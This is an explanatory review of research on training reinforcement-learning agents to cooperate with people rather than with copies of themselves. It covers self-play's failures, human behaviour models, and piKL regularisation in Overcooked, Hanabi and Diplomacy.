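# Training reinforcement learning agents to interact with people rather than with copies of themselves

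## Why self-play can fail when the partner is a person

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. To learn a game for two or more players, the agent also needs someone to play with. Training can take billions of moves, far more than any person would play, so the usual partner or opponent is another copy of the agent. This method, called self-play, has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker.

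In cooperative games, agents trained by self-play often score close to the maximum with copies of themselves but do badly with a human teammate, who plays in ways the copies never did. Since about 2019, researchers have proposed training the agent against a learned model of human behaviour, keeping self-play close to recorded human play, giving the agent varied artificial partners, and changing self-play so that the agent no longer settles on conventions that only its copies share. Self-play fails for more than one reason, and the right remedy depends on the cause.

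### The basic terms

An agent's policy gives a probability to each available action, based on what the agent has observed so far. The return is the sum of the rewards over one game, often with later rewards counted slightly less. J(π₁, π₂) is the average return that the policies π₁ and π₂ earn when they play a cooperative game together. Self-play searches for the pair of policies with the highest J, and it controls both policies during the search.

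A best response to a partner is the policy that earns the most with (or against) that partner. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the others. When self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium. Many games have several equally good equilibria, so the players need a convention, which is a shared choice of one of them. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, provided everybody does it.

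*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "zero-shot coordination" for working well with a new partner from the first encounter, without joint training. In the paper's version of the task, separate designers may agree on a training method but not on the resulting policies, and their finished agents must cooperate the first time they meet. Researchers usually measure this with cross-play, in which they run the same training method several times from different random starting points and pair agents from different runs. Hu and colleagues reasoned that if agents trained by the same method cannot work together, they are unlikely to succeed with people. Cross-play is popular partly because it costs far less than recruiting people.

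### What an equilibrium guarantees

Suppose self-play has found an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and suppose the agent's average score there is v. By definition the opponent cannot gain by switching to some other policy. Since the opponent gains exactly when the agent loses, no switch can push the agent's average below v:

score(π₁\*, π₂) ≥ v, for every opponent policy π₂.

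Here π₁\* is the agent's equilibrium policy. The agent doesn't need to know anything about the opponent. A person who plays strangely or badly can't lower the agent's payoff and may raise it.

In a common-payoff game, where all players receive the same reward, the same definition yields the opposite inequality. The partner cannot gain by switching, and the partner's gain is also the agent's, so every switch leaves the shared score where it was or lowers it:

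J(π₁\*, π₂) ≤ v, for every partner policy π₂.

The definition doesn't limit how far the score can fall. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that unlimited computing power would not help, because the space of workable conventions may be enormous and people use only a small part of it. In their example, agents that invent a language from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English.

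Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, note that the optimal policies of a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable, so pairing one player's policy from one equilibrium with the other player's policy from another also gives an equilibrium. In a cooperative game, policies paired this way may be incompatible.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the argument with two small game trees. In each, the agent moves left or right, then the human moves left or right, and the game ends with a score. In the competitive tree, the agent wants a high score and the human wants a low one. The agent goes right, because the human's best reply there, left, still gives it 3. The human mistakenly goes right, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree,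 both want a high score. The agent goes left, because the best outcome, 8, is on that side and it expects the human to choose it. The human takes the wrong branch, and both players get 1, the lowest score in the tree. The agent plans equally well in both trees and assumes in both that the human will play well, but the human's error hurts the agent only in the cooperative tree.

The trees show what can happen in a cooperative game, but experiments are needed to find out how often it happens. Mixed teams of people and self-play agents have done well at the video games Dota and Capture the Flag. Carroll and colleagues suggest that those teams may have succeeded because of the agents' individual skill, with little real coordination between agents and people.

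The zero-sum guarantee also holds only at a true equilibrium, which self-play may not reach in practice. KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play, plays far better than human professionals. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained solely to beat it, with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. They won more than 97% of their games against it at superhuman settings, although they lose to most amateurs. Their most effective strategy gets KataGo to let a large ring of its own stones be captured, and human experts have learned to do the same. KataGo's developer then added positions from such attacks to its training. Even so, an attacker described in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version while that version searched 65,536 positions a move. Self-play had made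 KataGo strong against ordinary good play but had not given it the theory's guarantee against every opponent.

### Two walkers in a corridor

Two people walking toward each other in a corridor face a minimal version of the cooperative problem. Each keeps to their own left or their own right. If both choose left or both choose right, they pass and score 1. Otherwise they collide and score 0.

Self-play solves this game quickly. The two copies eventually match by chance, the reward strengthens that choice, and neither then gains anything by trying the other side. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of self-play in cooperative games. A zero-sum opponent keeps producing new experience because it earns reward by finding the agent's weak spots, whereas cooperating copies that have found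 one good arrangement have no incentive to look for another.

Each training run therefore ends with an agent that scores 1 when paired with itself. Half the runs settle on left and half on right, so agents from separate runs score 0.5 together on average. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that learn this way to swerve left or right, and that crash half the time when they meet robots from another run.

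If 80% of people in the corridor keep right, and each person sticks to one habit, an agent whose training run ended on the right scores 0.8 with people and one whose run ended on the left scores 0.2. The average is again 0.5. We can compare these with three other agents. The first always keeps right because its designers know the 80% figure. The second doesn't have this information, so it picks a side at random when it first meets a person and afterwards copies what that person did. The third keeps right at the first meeting and copies the person afterwards.

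| Agent | First meeting | Average over ten meetings with the same person |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, side settled by chance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always keeps right | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Guesses, then copies | 0.5 | (0.5 + 9) / 10 = 0.95 |
| Starts right, then copies | 0.8 | (0.8 + 9) / 10 = 0.98 |

In a single meeting, only advance knowledge about people helps. The copying agent overtakes the one that always keeps right at the third meeting, with an average of 0.83, and by the tenth meeting advance knowledge adds only 0.03 to what copying achieves alone. However, the example favors copying because one meeting reveals everything there is to know about a person, a failed meeting loses at most one point, and the person never changes. If the person also copies, a pair that starts on mismatched sides will swap sides at every meeting and keep bumping into each other forever.

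### Three test games

Most of the research takes place in three games, which are much richer than the corridor.

Overcooked is a video game about a busy kitchen. Carroll and colleagues built the simplified version that researchers use, and more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination have used it, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Two cooks move about a grid. At each time step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both of them 20 points, and they try to serve as many as they can before time runs out. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) trained ten self-play agents separately on each of the five standard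 kitchen layouts, then compared each agent's score when paired with a copy of itself to its score when paired with the other agents.

| Layout | What it asks of the two cooks | Average score with own copy | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Share a small space without colliding | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Take the jobs that suit one's own side of the kitchen | 278 | 278 |
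| Coordination Ring | Get round a narrow loop without blocking each other | 214 | 96 |
| Forced Coordination | Divide the work, since neither cook can serve a soup alone | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | Pass onions over the counter instead of carrying them round it | 163 | 59 |

In the first two kitchens, agents from separate training runs work together almost as well as copies of the same agent. Gessler and colleagues infer that these layouts allow few high-scoring strategies, so an agent seldom encounters unfamiliar play from a partner trained in another run. In Counter Circuit, a pair from separate runs serves about three soups, while a pair of copies serves eight. Self-play can therefore work well in a common-payoff game if the task leaves the partners little to agree on. However, people may use a kitchen in ways that no self-play run has tried, and self-play agents did poorly with human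 partners in the 2019 experiments of Carroll and colleagues.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) made it a standard test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order, for at most 25 points. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight information tokens to give a hint that identifies all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a player plays a card that fits no stack, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when it loses the third. Some researchers then set the score to 0, while others count the cards already in place.

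Since hints are scarce, good players read more into them than they literally contain. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated the chance that each played card would fail, given only the literal hints and the visible cards. In human pairs, cards failed 26.2 percentage points less often than predicted, while in pairs of simple rule-based programs they failed 0.6 points more often. The human games came from a website whose community publishes its own system of conventions, so casual players probably depend on conventions less. A partner who merely tends to hint at playable cards would also make failures less frequent than predicted, even without agreed conventions.

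Self-play agents also develop strange codes. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. Such an agent scores very well with its own partner, and Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, cite an average of 24.61 out of 25 for the best method. But it can do much worse with unfamiliar partners. One leading type of agent that Hu and colleagues tested scored 23.97 with its training partner and 2.52 in cross-play. They also invited 20 members of a board game club to play with a self-play agent of a related type. That agent had scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but it averaged 9.15 with people, even under the lenient way of counting. An agent can therefore score well in cross-play with closely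 related agents and still score poorly with people, so cross-play is more useful for ruling agents out than for approving them.

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game played on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres. A player who controls 18 of them wins. In a draw, the players share the points in proportion to the square of the number of centres each holds. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can hold its position, move, carry another unit across water, or support another unit's move or defence. Support works only if it matches the other unit's order exactly, so allies have to anticipate each other. In the "no-press" version, which most of this research uses, players cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

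One player's success in Diplomacy comes at the others' expense, but the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not apply because two of the seven players can gain together while a third loses. In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA, an agent trained by self-play with no human data, in both a two-player variant and the full game. In the two-player variant, France against Austria, DORA averaged 78% against top human players, after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, an average performance earns one seventh of the points, or 14.3%. A single DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program built on records of human games, earned 11%. A single SearchBot among six DORAs earned only 1.1%, so weakness at the full game does not by itself explain DORA's result. Agents from two separate DORA training runs also did poorly with each other. A lone agent from one run among six from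 the other earned 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which run was outnumbered. SearchBot is only a stand-in for people, but these results are what one would expect if self-play had found an equilibrium far from the human one.

Self-play does work in some multiplayer games. Agents trained by self-play have beaten strong human players at six-player poker, where the rules give players little reason to team up.

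### Why an agent fails with a particular partner

A drop like the one from 163 to 59 in Counter Circuit can have several causes. Gessler and colleagues exclude poor training, which would hurt an agent with any partner. The remaining causes are incompatible conventions and situations that the agent never met in training. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) adds differences in skill.

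Self-play can fail when both partners are competent but have learned incompatible conventions. In Coordination Ring, Carroll and colleagues saw that a self-play agent usually expects players to move in one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, in any given part of the task. People have no fixed preference, and the agent keeps colliding with them until they give way. Hu and colleagues found a pair of Hanabi agents in which one hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card" while the other took the same hint to mean "play your second card". More practice with their own copies would only have reinforced these habits.

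An agent can also fail with strangers when the task doesn't require partners to agree on a convention. Gessler and colleagues constructed a guessing game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Every button has two light bulbs, one with an odd number and one with an even number, and the animal determines which of the two lights up. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He can always be right, whichever button Alice presses, if he looks only at whether the number is odd or even. Self-play agents still failed with strangers, because each Bob had learned only the few bulbs that his own Alice used and had not learned how to respond to the others. A Bob who had trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with everyone. Agents also fail in unfamiliar situations in Cramped Room, the easiest Overcooked kitchen. When a person leaves plates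 on several counters, which the agents' copies never do, published agents may stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion, even though they are able to take every step towards the next soup. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations explain most of the failure with strangers in Overcooked.

People can also be slower or clumsier than the agent assumes. Besides learning agents, Carroll and colleagues tested a planner, a program that computes a near-optimal plan for both cooks, carries out one step, and replans after seeing what the partner did. It can therefore handle unfamiliar situations, but it still performed far worse with a simulated human than with itself. Much of the drop seemed to occur because it assumed the partner would move by the shortest path, when people move much more slowly. Overcooked runs at ten steps a second, and a person takes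 only three or four actions in that time, according to *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025). The agents in that study had to slow down to a human pace, which may have impaired their long-term planning.

These causes overlap, because a slow partner also leaves the kitchen in states that two fast copies of the agent would never produce, but they need different remedies. Practice in a wider range of situations can help an agent that freezes in front of a crowded counter, and practice with weaker partners can teach it to allow for delay. Neither kind of practice teaches it which way around the ring a particular person will walk. For that, it needs evidence about people or the ability to watch the person and adjust.

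## Training against a model of human behaviour

An agent can practise with a program that imitates people instead of with a copy of itself. Carroll and colleagues argued for this in 2019, saying that self-play already models the partner, but models it badly, as a copy of the agent. When they used different policies to predict what people had done in games with their agents, the self-play policies predicted poorly, while simple imitations of human players did reasonably well. Wrong expectations about the partner can greatly reduce the payoff in a common-payoff game, so a rough imitation of a person should be a better training partner than an exact copy of the agent.

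They tested this with the simplest human model they could build, reasoning that if a naive model helped, more sophisticated ones would too.

### From recorded games to a training partner

Carroll and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to play Overcooked in pairs. They discarded games that ended early or scored less than roughly what one person could manage alone. This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, typically about 16. Each game lasted about 1,200 time steps, so the games for a typical kitchen add up to roughly 45 minutes of play at the speed of their later experiment.

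They divided each kitchen's games at random into two halves and learned a separate human model from each half by behaviour cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. A neural network receives a description of the situation s and outputs a probability for each of the six possible actions. Training adjusts the network to maximise

Σ log p(aₜ | sₜ),

where the sum runs over all recorded steps and aₜ is the action the person took at step t. The network gets no reward for serving soup and learns only what a person would probably do next. With so few games to learn from, the researchers described each situation by 64 hand-picked numbers, such as the position of the nearest onion relative to the player, instead of the full contents of the kitchen.

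The researchers trained the agent with one of the two models as its partner, then tested the finished agent with the other, the human proxy, which stood in for people. They chose a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training partner because real people usually play better than models that imitate them.

The training partner then became part of the environment. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that situation s turns into s′ when the agent does a and the partner does b, and let π̂ be the cloned model. The agent now faces a one-player game with the transition probabilities

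P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π̂(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b).

The agent treats the second cook as part of its environment, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can search for the policy π with the highest J(π, π̂), which is the best response to the cloned human. An agent trained this way is a human-model agent.

Agents that met a competent clone from the start often never learned to cook, because the clone earned the shared reward without them. So Carroll and colleagues began with self-play and gradually replaced it with games against the clone. In Cramped Room, for example, the changeover started after 500,000 steps and ended after 3 million. Forced Coordination didn't need the initial self-play, since neither cook can earn anything there alone.

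### Results with the human proxy

An agent might score low with the human proxy because it is badly prepared, or only because the proxy plays poorly. To separate the two explanations, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with the proxy itself. This "gold standard" agent has practised with the partner it will meet, so its score indicates how well an agent could do with that partner. It scored lower than self-play agents do with their own copies, because the proxy is a weaker player. But self-play agents paired with the proxy scored far below the gold standard, and the proxy's weakness cannot explain that gap.

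Self-play agents struggled to perform as well as the cloned model did when it played in their place. Agents from population-based training had the same difficulty. In that method, three agents practised with one another, and altered copies of the best regularly replaced the worst. The human-model agent outperformed both and came closer to the gold standard.

These numbers probably overstate how well an agent trained this way plays with people, because the proxy and the training partner came from the same method and the same pool of games. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the two probably resemble each other more than either resembles a person. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) declined to score human-model agents with a proxy, arguing that such agents can easily exploit the test. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans,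 Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compares games played by the 2019 clones and by people in three of the kitchens, and finds human play that the clones never reproduce.

### Results with people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people. Each played all five kitchens with a single type of agent, so the study compared different groups of people. The type of agent had a significant effect on the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). Teams with the human-model agent scored higher than teams with the self-play agent (p = .01) or the agent from population-based training (p < .01), and in some cases higher than two people playing together.

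The human-model agent had the advantage in three of the five kitchens and roughly tied with the better of its rivals in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the quality of the clone explains the difference. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, clones paired with themselves scored well below the average person, so the agent had trained for a much worse partner than the one it met. They also noticed that in one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, the agent had learned to leave most of the hard work to the clone.

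The lead over self-play also depends on which games are included. Many participants knew that they were playing with an AI and spent their time getting in its way or watching what it would do. The researchers removed 41 games, some for this reason and others because they were broken. With the uncooperative games included, the human-model agent still beat population-based training, but its lead over self-play just missed significance (p = .06). Removing the uncooperative games is reasonable for measuring how well the agent cooperates with willing partners, but a deployed agent would also meet unwilling ones.

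*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* supports the basic finding with a larger DeepMind experiment, in which 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents from every training method. The human-model agent again outscored self-play (p < .001). Its number of deliveries did not differ significantly from that of an agent trained in a group of 32 learning together, but people preferred the human-model agent as a partner (p = .003). The researchers had recorded only five games between people per kitchen. They used half of that data to build the clone that the human-model agent trained with, and the other half to build the human proxy.

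The performance gap between the self-play agent and the human-model agent was smaller with people than with the proxy. People learn an agent's habits during a game and work around them, which a cloned model cannot do, and this mainly helps the agent that adapts less. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried a finished soup along the same path to the counter, even when a person stood there, and people learned to stay out of the way.

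Carroll and colleagues also offer some speculative observations about what the human-model agent had gained. Asymmetric Advantages has two pots, and the self-play agent used only the top one, so it would stand waiting for the person to empty that pot while the person was busy filling the bottom one. The human-model agent used whichever pot suited the moment. In Coordination Ring, where self-play agents kept colliding with people, the human-model agent led in some tasks and followed in others. It insisted on the shorter route when fetching a soup with a plate in hand, even if a person was in the way, but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions. The DeepMind researchers did not find the same flexibility when they measured pot use. People divided their work almost evenly between two pots, while the human-model agent strongly favoured one, much as the self-play agent did.

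### Where cloned models go wrong

A cloned model is reliable only in situations like those in its data, and its own mistakes lead it into unfamiliar ones. Suppose the clone has a 1% chance at each step of doing something no recorded player did. Over a game of 400 steps, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. Further errors are more likely after that, because the clone is no longer in a situation like those in its data. The 2019 clones sometimes walked into each other repeatedly, and the researchers had to add a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same position.

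Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because the agent is rewarded for whatever works with the clone, even if it would never work with a person. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) describe how the agent tries out situations during training that two people would not have produced together. If the clone happens to behave helpfully in one of them, the agent learns to steer it there. Carroll and colleagues suggested periodically collecting new games between people and the current agent and retraining the clone on them. This would correct these errors, but it requires people at every round.

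Data is the other limitation. Each kitchen in the 2019 experiments had its own recorded games, its own clone and its own agent. Yang and colleagues tried to learn one human model for a family of about 10¹³ small kitchens. For practical reasons they replaced people with a simulated human, a program tuned to real play, and recorded it in 40 kitchens, one game in each. They used half of this data for training. No short list of features would suit every kitchen, so the network had to take the entire grid as input.

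A model trained by ordinary behaviour cloning did not deliver a single soup in any of the five test kitchens. An agent trained with this clone did worse with the simulated human than an agent trained by self-play. This limits the claim that even a crude model of people is better than none, since the 2019 clones were crude but could make soup. Yang and colleagues conclude that without a sufficiently good human model, assuming that people play optimally works better, at least in Overcooked.

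The failed clone was also hard to detect by the usual measure, because it predicted actions on held-out data about as well as clones that could cook. People in Overcooked wait in more than half of all time steps because the game runs faster than they act. A model can therefore predict their moves well on average by putting too much probability on waiting, yet still be an unusable partner.

### Better models from little data

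Yang and colleagues improved the model of human behaviour with a simple change to its starting settings. A neural network normally starts from random settings, which amounts to assuming that people act at random until the data shows otherwise. They instead started from the settings of a self-play agent that already played well in the whole family of kitchens, then trained it on the human data. Because the network could already make soup, it needed the scarce data only to learn how people differ from a near-perfect cook. The resulting models scored much closer to the simulated human, and agents trained with them got the best results in almost all of the test kitchens, sometimes by slim margins. The method has not shown the same benefit with real people, and the simulated human differed from a self-play agent mainly in speed, which may be an unusually easy difference to learn.

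In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) kept the cloned model but changed how the agent trained with it. They scored agents on hand-designed situations with an obvious right response, such as taking over the work when the partner has walked away from the keyboard. Training with 20 clones instead of one raised these scores, even though all 20 had learned from the same games and differed only in their random starting point. Starting each training game from a position taken from recorded human play also raised these scores, but not the average score with simulated partners.

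Knott and colleagues hand-coded a partner that chose among kitchen jobs, with adjustable settings for slowness, mistakes and attention to the other player. This program handled most of the test situations, far better than any learned agent. But agents trained with it did worse overall than agents trained with clones, and training with a group of such partners was usually no better than training with one. The researchers suspect that the group was too varied to learn from. No trained agent passed more than 65% of the tests.

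There is another way to model human error, which needs no recordings if the goal of the task is known. The standard version, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that a person tries to do well but chooses somewhat randomly:

p(τ) ∝ exp(β · return of τ).

Here τ is a complete course of action. When β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick any course, and when β is large, they almost always pick the best one.

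Under Boltzmann rationality, each choice is independent of the person's earlier choices in the same situation, but real people have habits and repeat their errors. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who has walked to work by a slightly longer route four days in a row. The model still predicts the shortest route for the fifth day.

Clones can have the same defect. In the corridor where 80% of people keep right, a clone that sees only the current situation goes right with probability 0.8 at every meeting, although each real person always uses the same side. The best response to the clone is to keep right every time, which averages 0.8. An agent that starts on the right and then copies the other person would average 0.98 over ten meetings with the same real person, but training with this clone gives an agent no reason to learn to copy.

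Laidlaw and Dragan's solution was to apply the same formula to whole policies:

p(π) ∝ exp(β · average return of π).

The model draws one policy for each simulated person, who keeps it for the whole game. Watching a person makes some policies more likely than others, so if someone has taken the longer route on earlier days, the model predicts the longer route for day five. The network trained to implement this model takes the situation and a list of random numbers as inputs. Each list produces a different simulated person, and training rewards the network for high returns and for variety among these people.

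Boltzmann rationality and a self-play agent both did no better than random guessing at predicting what people did in recorded games from three Overcooked kitchens. The new model did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, although it had not learned from any human games and adjusted to each player during a game lasting less than three minutes. It still assumes that people are fairly close to optimal and that the researchers know what those people are trying to achieve. Both assumptions are easier to accept in a cooking game than in most jobs.

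Liang and colleagues also modelled people as varied but individually consistent, and they learned the variation from recorded games. One network compresses a game into a short code for the player's style, and another predicts the player's next action from the code and the game so far. Drawing a new code produces a new partner. With only 20 to 50 human games, the method improved on the ordinary human-model agent in just one of two kitchens. It worked better when the networks first learned from plentiful games between artificial agents. The researchers then used the human games to adjust the networks and to find the range of codes that produce human-like play. In a study with 80 people, the agent trained this way scored highest in both kitchens, 60% and 43% above the strongest established methods. A small amount of human data seems most useful for selecting among behaviours that a model has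 already learned from other data.

Other work has tried to make the errors more realistic. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the fixed β with one that depends on the situation, so the same person can be careful at one point and careless at another. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) uses training partners with built-in cognitive limits, and a study with 100 people is planned.

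### Is noise enough?

Carroll and colleagues raised the possibility that any erratic partner might have helped the agent as much as the clone did, whether or not it resembled a person. A clone picks its actions at random according to the probabilities it has learned, so it is more erratic than a self-play partner and exposes the agent to a wider range of situations.

They thought this unlikely for two reasons. The first was that population-based training should also prepare an agent for more variety, yet it failed with people. This is weak evidence, because the population had only three members, and the DeepMind researchers later suggested that such a small group may have lost its diversity. The second was the planner's failure with the human proxy, which is better evidence because unfamiliar situations cannot explain it. A planner that had the exact model of the proxy did much better. Every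 program in the planning experiments always chose its most probable action, so noise cannot explain the gain. However, a planner that used the other clone as its model of the proxy got stuck in endless loops and scored very little. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the value of accurate knowledge of the partner than for the value of the rough knowledge that behaviour cloning provides.

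Laidlaw and Dragan's experiments come closer to a direct test. A Boltzmann-rational partner is noisy but has no consistent habits, and agents trained with one tended to do poorly with a human proxy. Agents trained with partners that had consistent habits did better in all three kitchens and came close to the human-model agent. The partner therefore needed more than noise, but it did not have to be trained on human data. The remaining gap may be smaller than it looks, because the test used a cloned proxy, which favours the human-model agent.

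Carroll and colleagues had conceded that practice in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and in the DeepMind study an agent trained with varied artificial partners and no human data beat the human-model agent. Liang and colleagues found the opposite result in a harder kitchen, where cooks choose between onion and tomato soup and one wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. There, the ordinary human-model agent outscored the three established methods that train directly with artificial partners. When there are more ways to work, artificial partners are less likely to find the ones people use, which may be why human data helped more in that kitchen.

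## Self-play held close to human behaviour

A human-model agent trains with a fixed imitation of people, and it performs worse when the imitation plays worse than they do. Researchers can instead let the agent learn by self-play or search, and use the same recordings to penalise it for departing from what people do. The agent learns to play well from the reward, and the penalty favours the most human-like of the ways of playing that would earn the same reward in self-play.

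### Choosing a convention from a few observations

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, proposed an early version of this. They assume that the agent will join a group whose members already follow some equilibrium. A handful of recorded actions says little about how to act in most situations, but it may rule out every equilibrium except one. In a small game, the agent could list all the equilibria and pick the one that fits the recordings best. Larger games have too many, so Lerer and Peysakhovich run self-play with the objective

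return + λ Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over the recorded pairs of a situation s and an action a. The second term is the behaviour-cloning objective, and λ sets its weight.

The approach was tested in a traffic game in which ten agents drive around a grid, earning a point for each destination they reach and losing five for hitting another agent. Twenty self-play runs produced two conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right, and an agent that had learned one convention did worse among nine agents that had learned the other. Adding twenty recorded actions to training, two for each of the ten agents, was enough for an agent to learn which side of the road the group used. Cloning the same twenty actions did not produce a competent driver.

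In a second game, a speaker uses one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, so speakers and listeners from separate training runs failed to communicate. A modest number of recordings also fixed this problem.

In the third game, two players can gather plants for one point each or step on a stag together for five points each. Self-play pairs never learned to hunt the stag, because hunting scores nothing unless the partner hunts too. Agents trained with recordings of stag hunters often reached the better equilibrium, in which both players hunt, and they scored more than self-play agents do with their own partners.

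The extra term can also create bad equilibria. Suppose five agents each choose A or B, and each earns a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. Everyone choosing A is stable, and so is everyone choosing B. If the recordings force one agent to choose A, the other four can still settle on B, and this mixture becomes stable. Lerer and Peysakhovich recommend shrinking λ towards zero during training as a precaution, although a constant λ caused no trouble in their games. All their test partners were artificial and followed a single convention, which real groups of people may not do.

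### The piKL rule

Recorded actions apply directly only to the situations in which someone took them. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) instead compares the agent with a model of human play at every decision. Its method, piKL, starts from a policy τ, called the anchor, that is learned by imitation. As in Overcooked, imitation policies tend to play worse than the people they copy. For example, the strongest of the Maia chess programs learned from players rated 1900 to 1999 but plays below that level except in very fast games. piKL therefore uses search to improve on the anchor without moving far from it.

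Let Q(a) be the value that search estimates for action a. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ), where KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log (π(a) / τ(a)).

The second quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more weight on actions that people rarely take. Combining the two sums gives

−λ Σ π(a) log [π(a) / (τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ))].

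The products τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) do not add up to 1, but dividing each by their total Z turns them into a policy, π\*. The objective is then

λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π\*).

Z does not depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the best the agent can do is to make the second term zero by playing π\*:

π\*(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

If τ gives every action the same probability, this is Boltzmann rationality with β = 1/λ. A human anchor adds information about which actions people favour for reasons other than their value.

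Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and search gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 2. With λ = 1, multiplying each action's human probability by the exponential of its value gives 0.9 · e¹ ≈ 2.45 for A and 0.1 · e² ≈ 0.74 for B.

| λ | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.455 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 |

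The agent is more likely to choose B than A when B's value exceeds A's by more than λ · log(τ(A)/τ(B)). If people never take an action, its τ is 0 and the agent never takes it either, however high its estimated value.

In a game, an action's value also depends on what the other players do. Suppose two copies of an agent follow the piKL rule in the corridor where 80% of people keep right. If each copy keeps right with probability p, then keeping right is worth p and keeping left is worth 1 − p. With λ = 1, the copies can only settle at p ≈ 0.90, so they still collide in 18% of meetings. With λ = 0.3, they can only settle at p ≈ 0.99, and they collide in 2%. With λ = 0.1, they can settle on almost always keeping right or almost always keeping left, much as they could without human data. A large λ therefore makes the agent copy people's inconsistency, but if λ is too small, the agent may learn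 a convention that people don't share.

Jacob and colleagues found settings that played better than the anchor, the imitation policy, without being less human-like. In no-press Diplomacy, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it outperformed search without an anchor in both score and prediction. In chess and Go, the standard search method already contains a similar penalty, so they only had to supply a human policy and adjust the penalty's weight. This raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated around 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. These gains are small, but some of the settings that achieved them also won more than 90% of games against the imitation policy. No people played with or against the agents in these experiments.

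### Diplodocus and the Diplomacy tournament

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues added piKL to self-play training for no-press Diplomacy. They called the method RL-DiL-piKL and the resulting agent Diplodocus. Its training closely follows that of DORA, which had learned without human data. On each turn, one neural network proposes plausible sets of orders for all seven players, and another estimates how good the resulting positions would be. The program then simulates the turn many times. After each simulation, it updates the average value of every set of orders, given what the other players chose, and recalculates each player's policy. The final policies and values become training data for the two networks.

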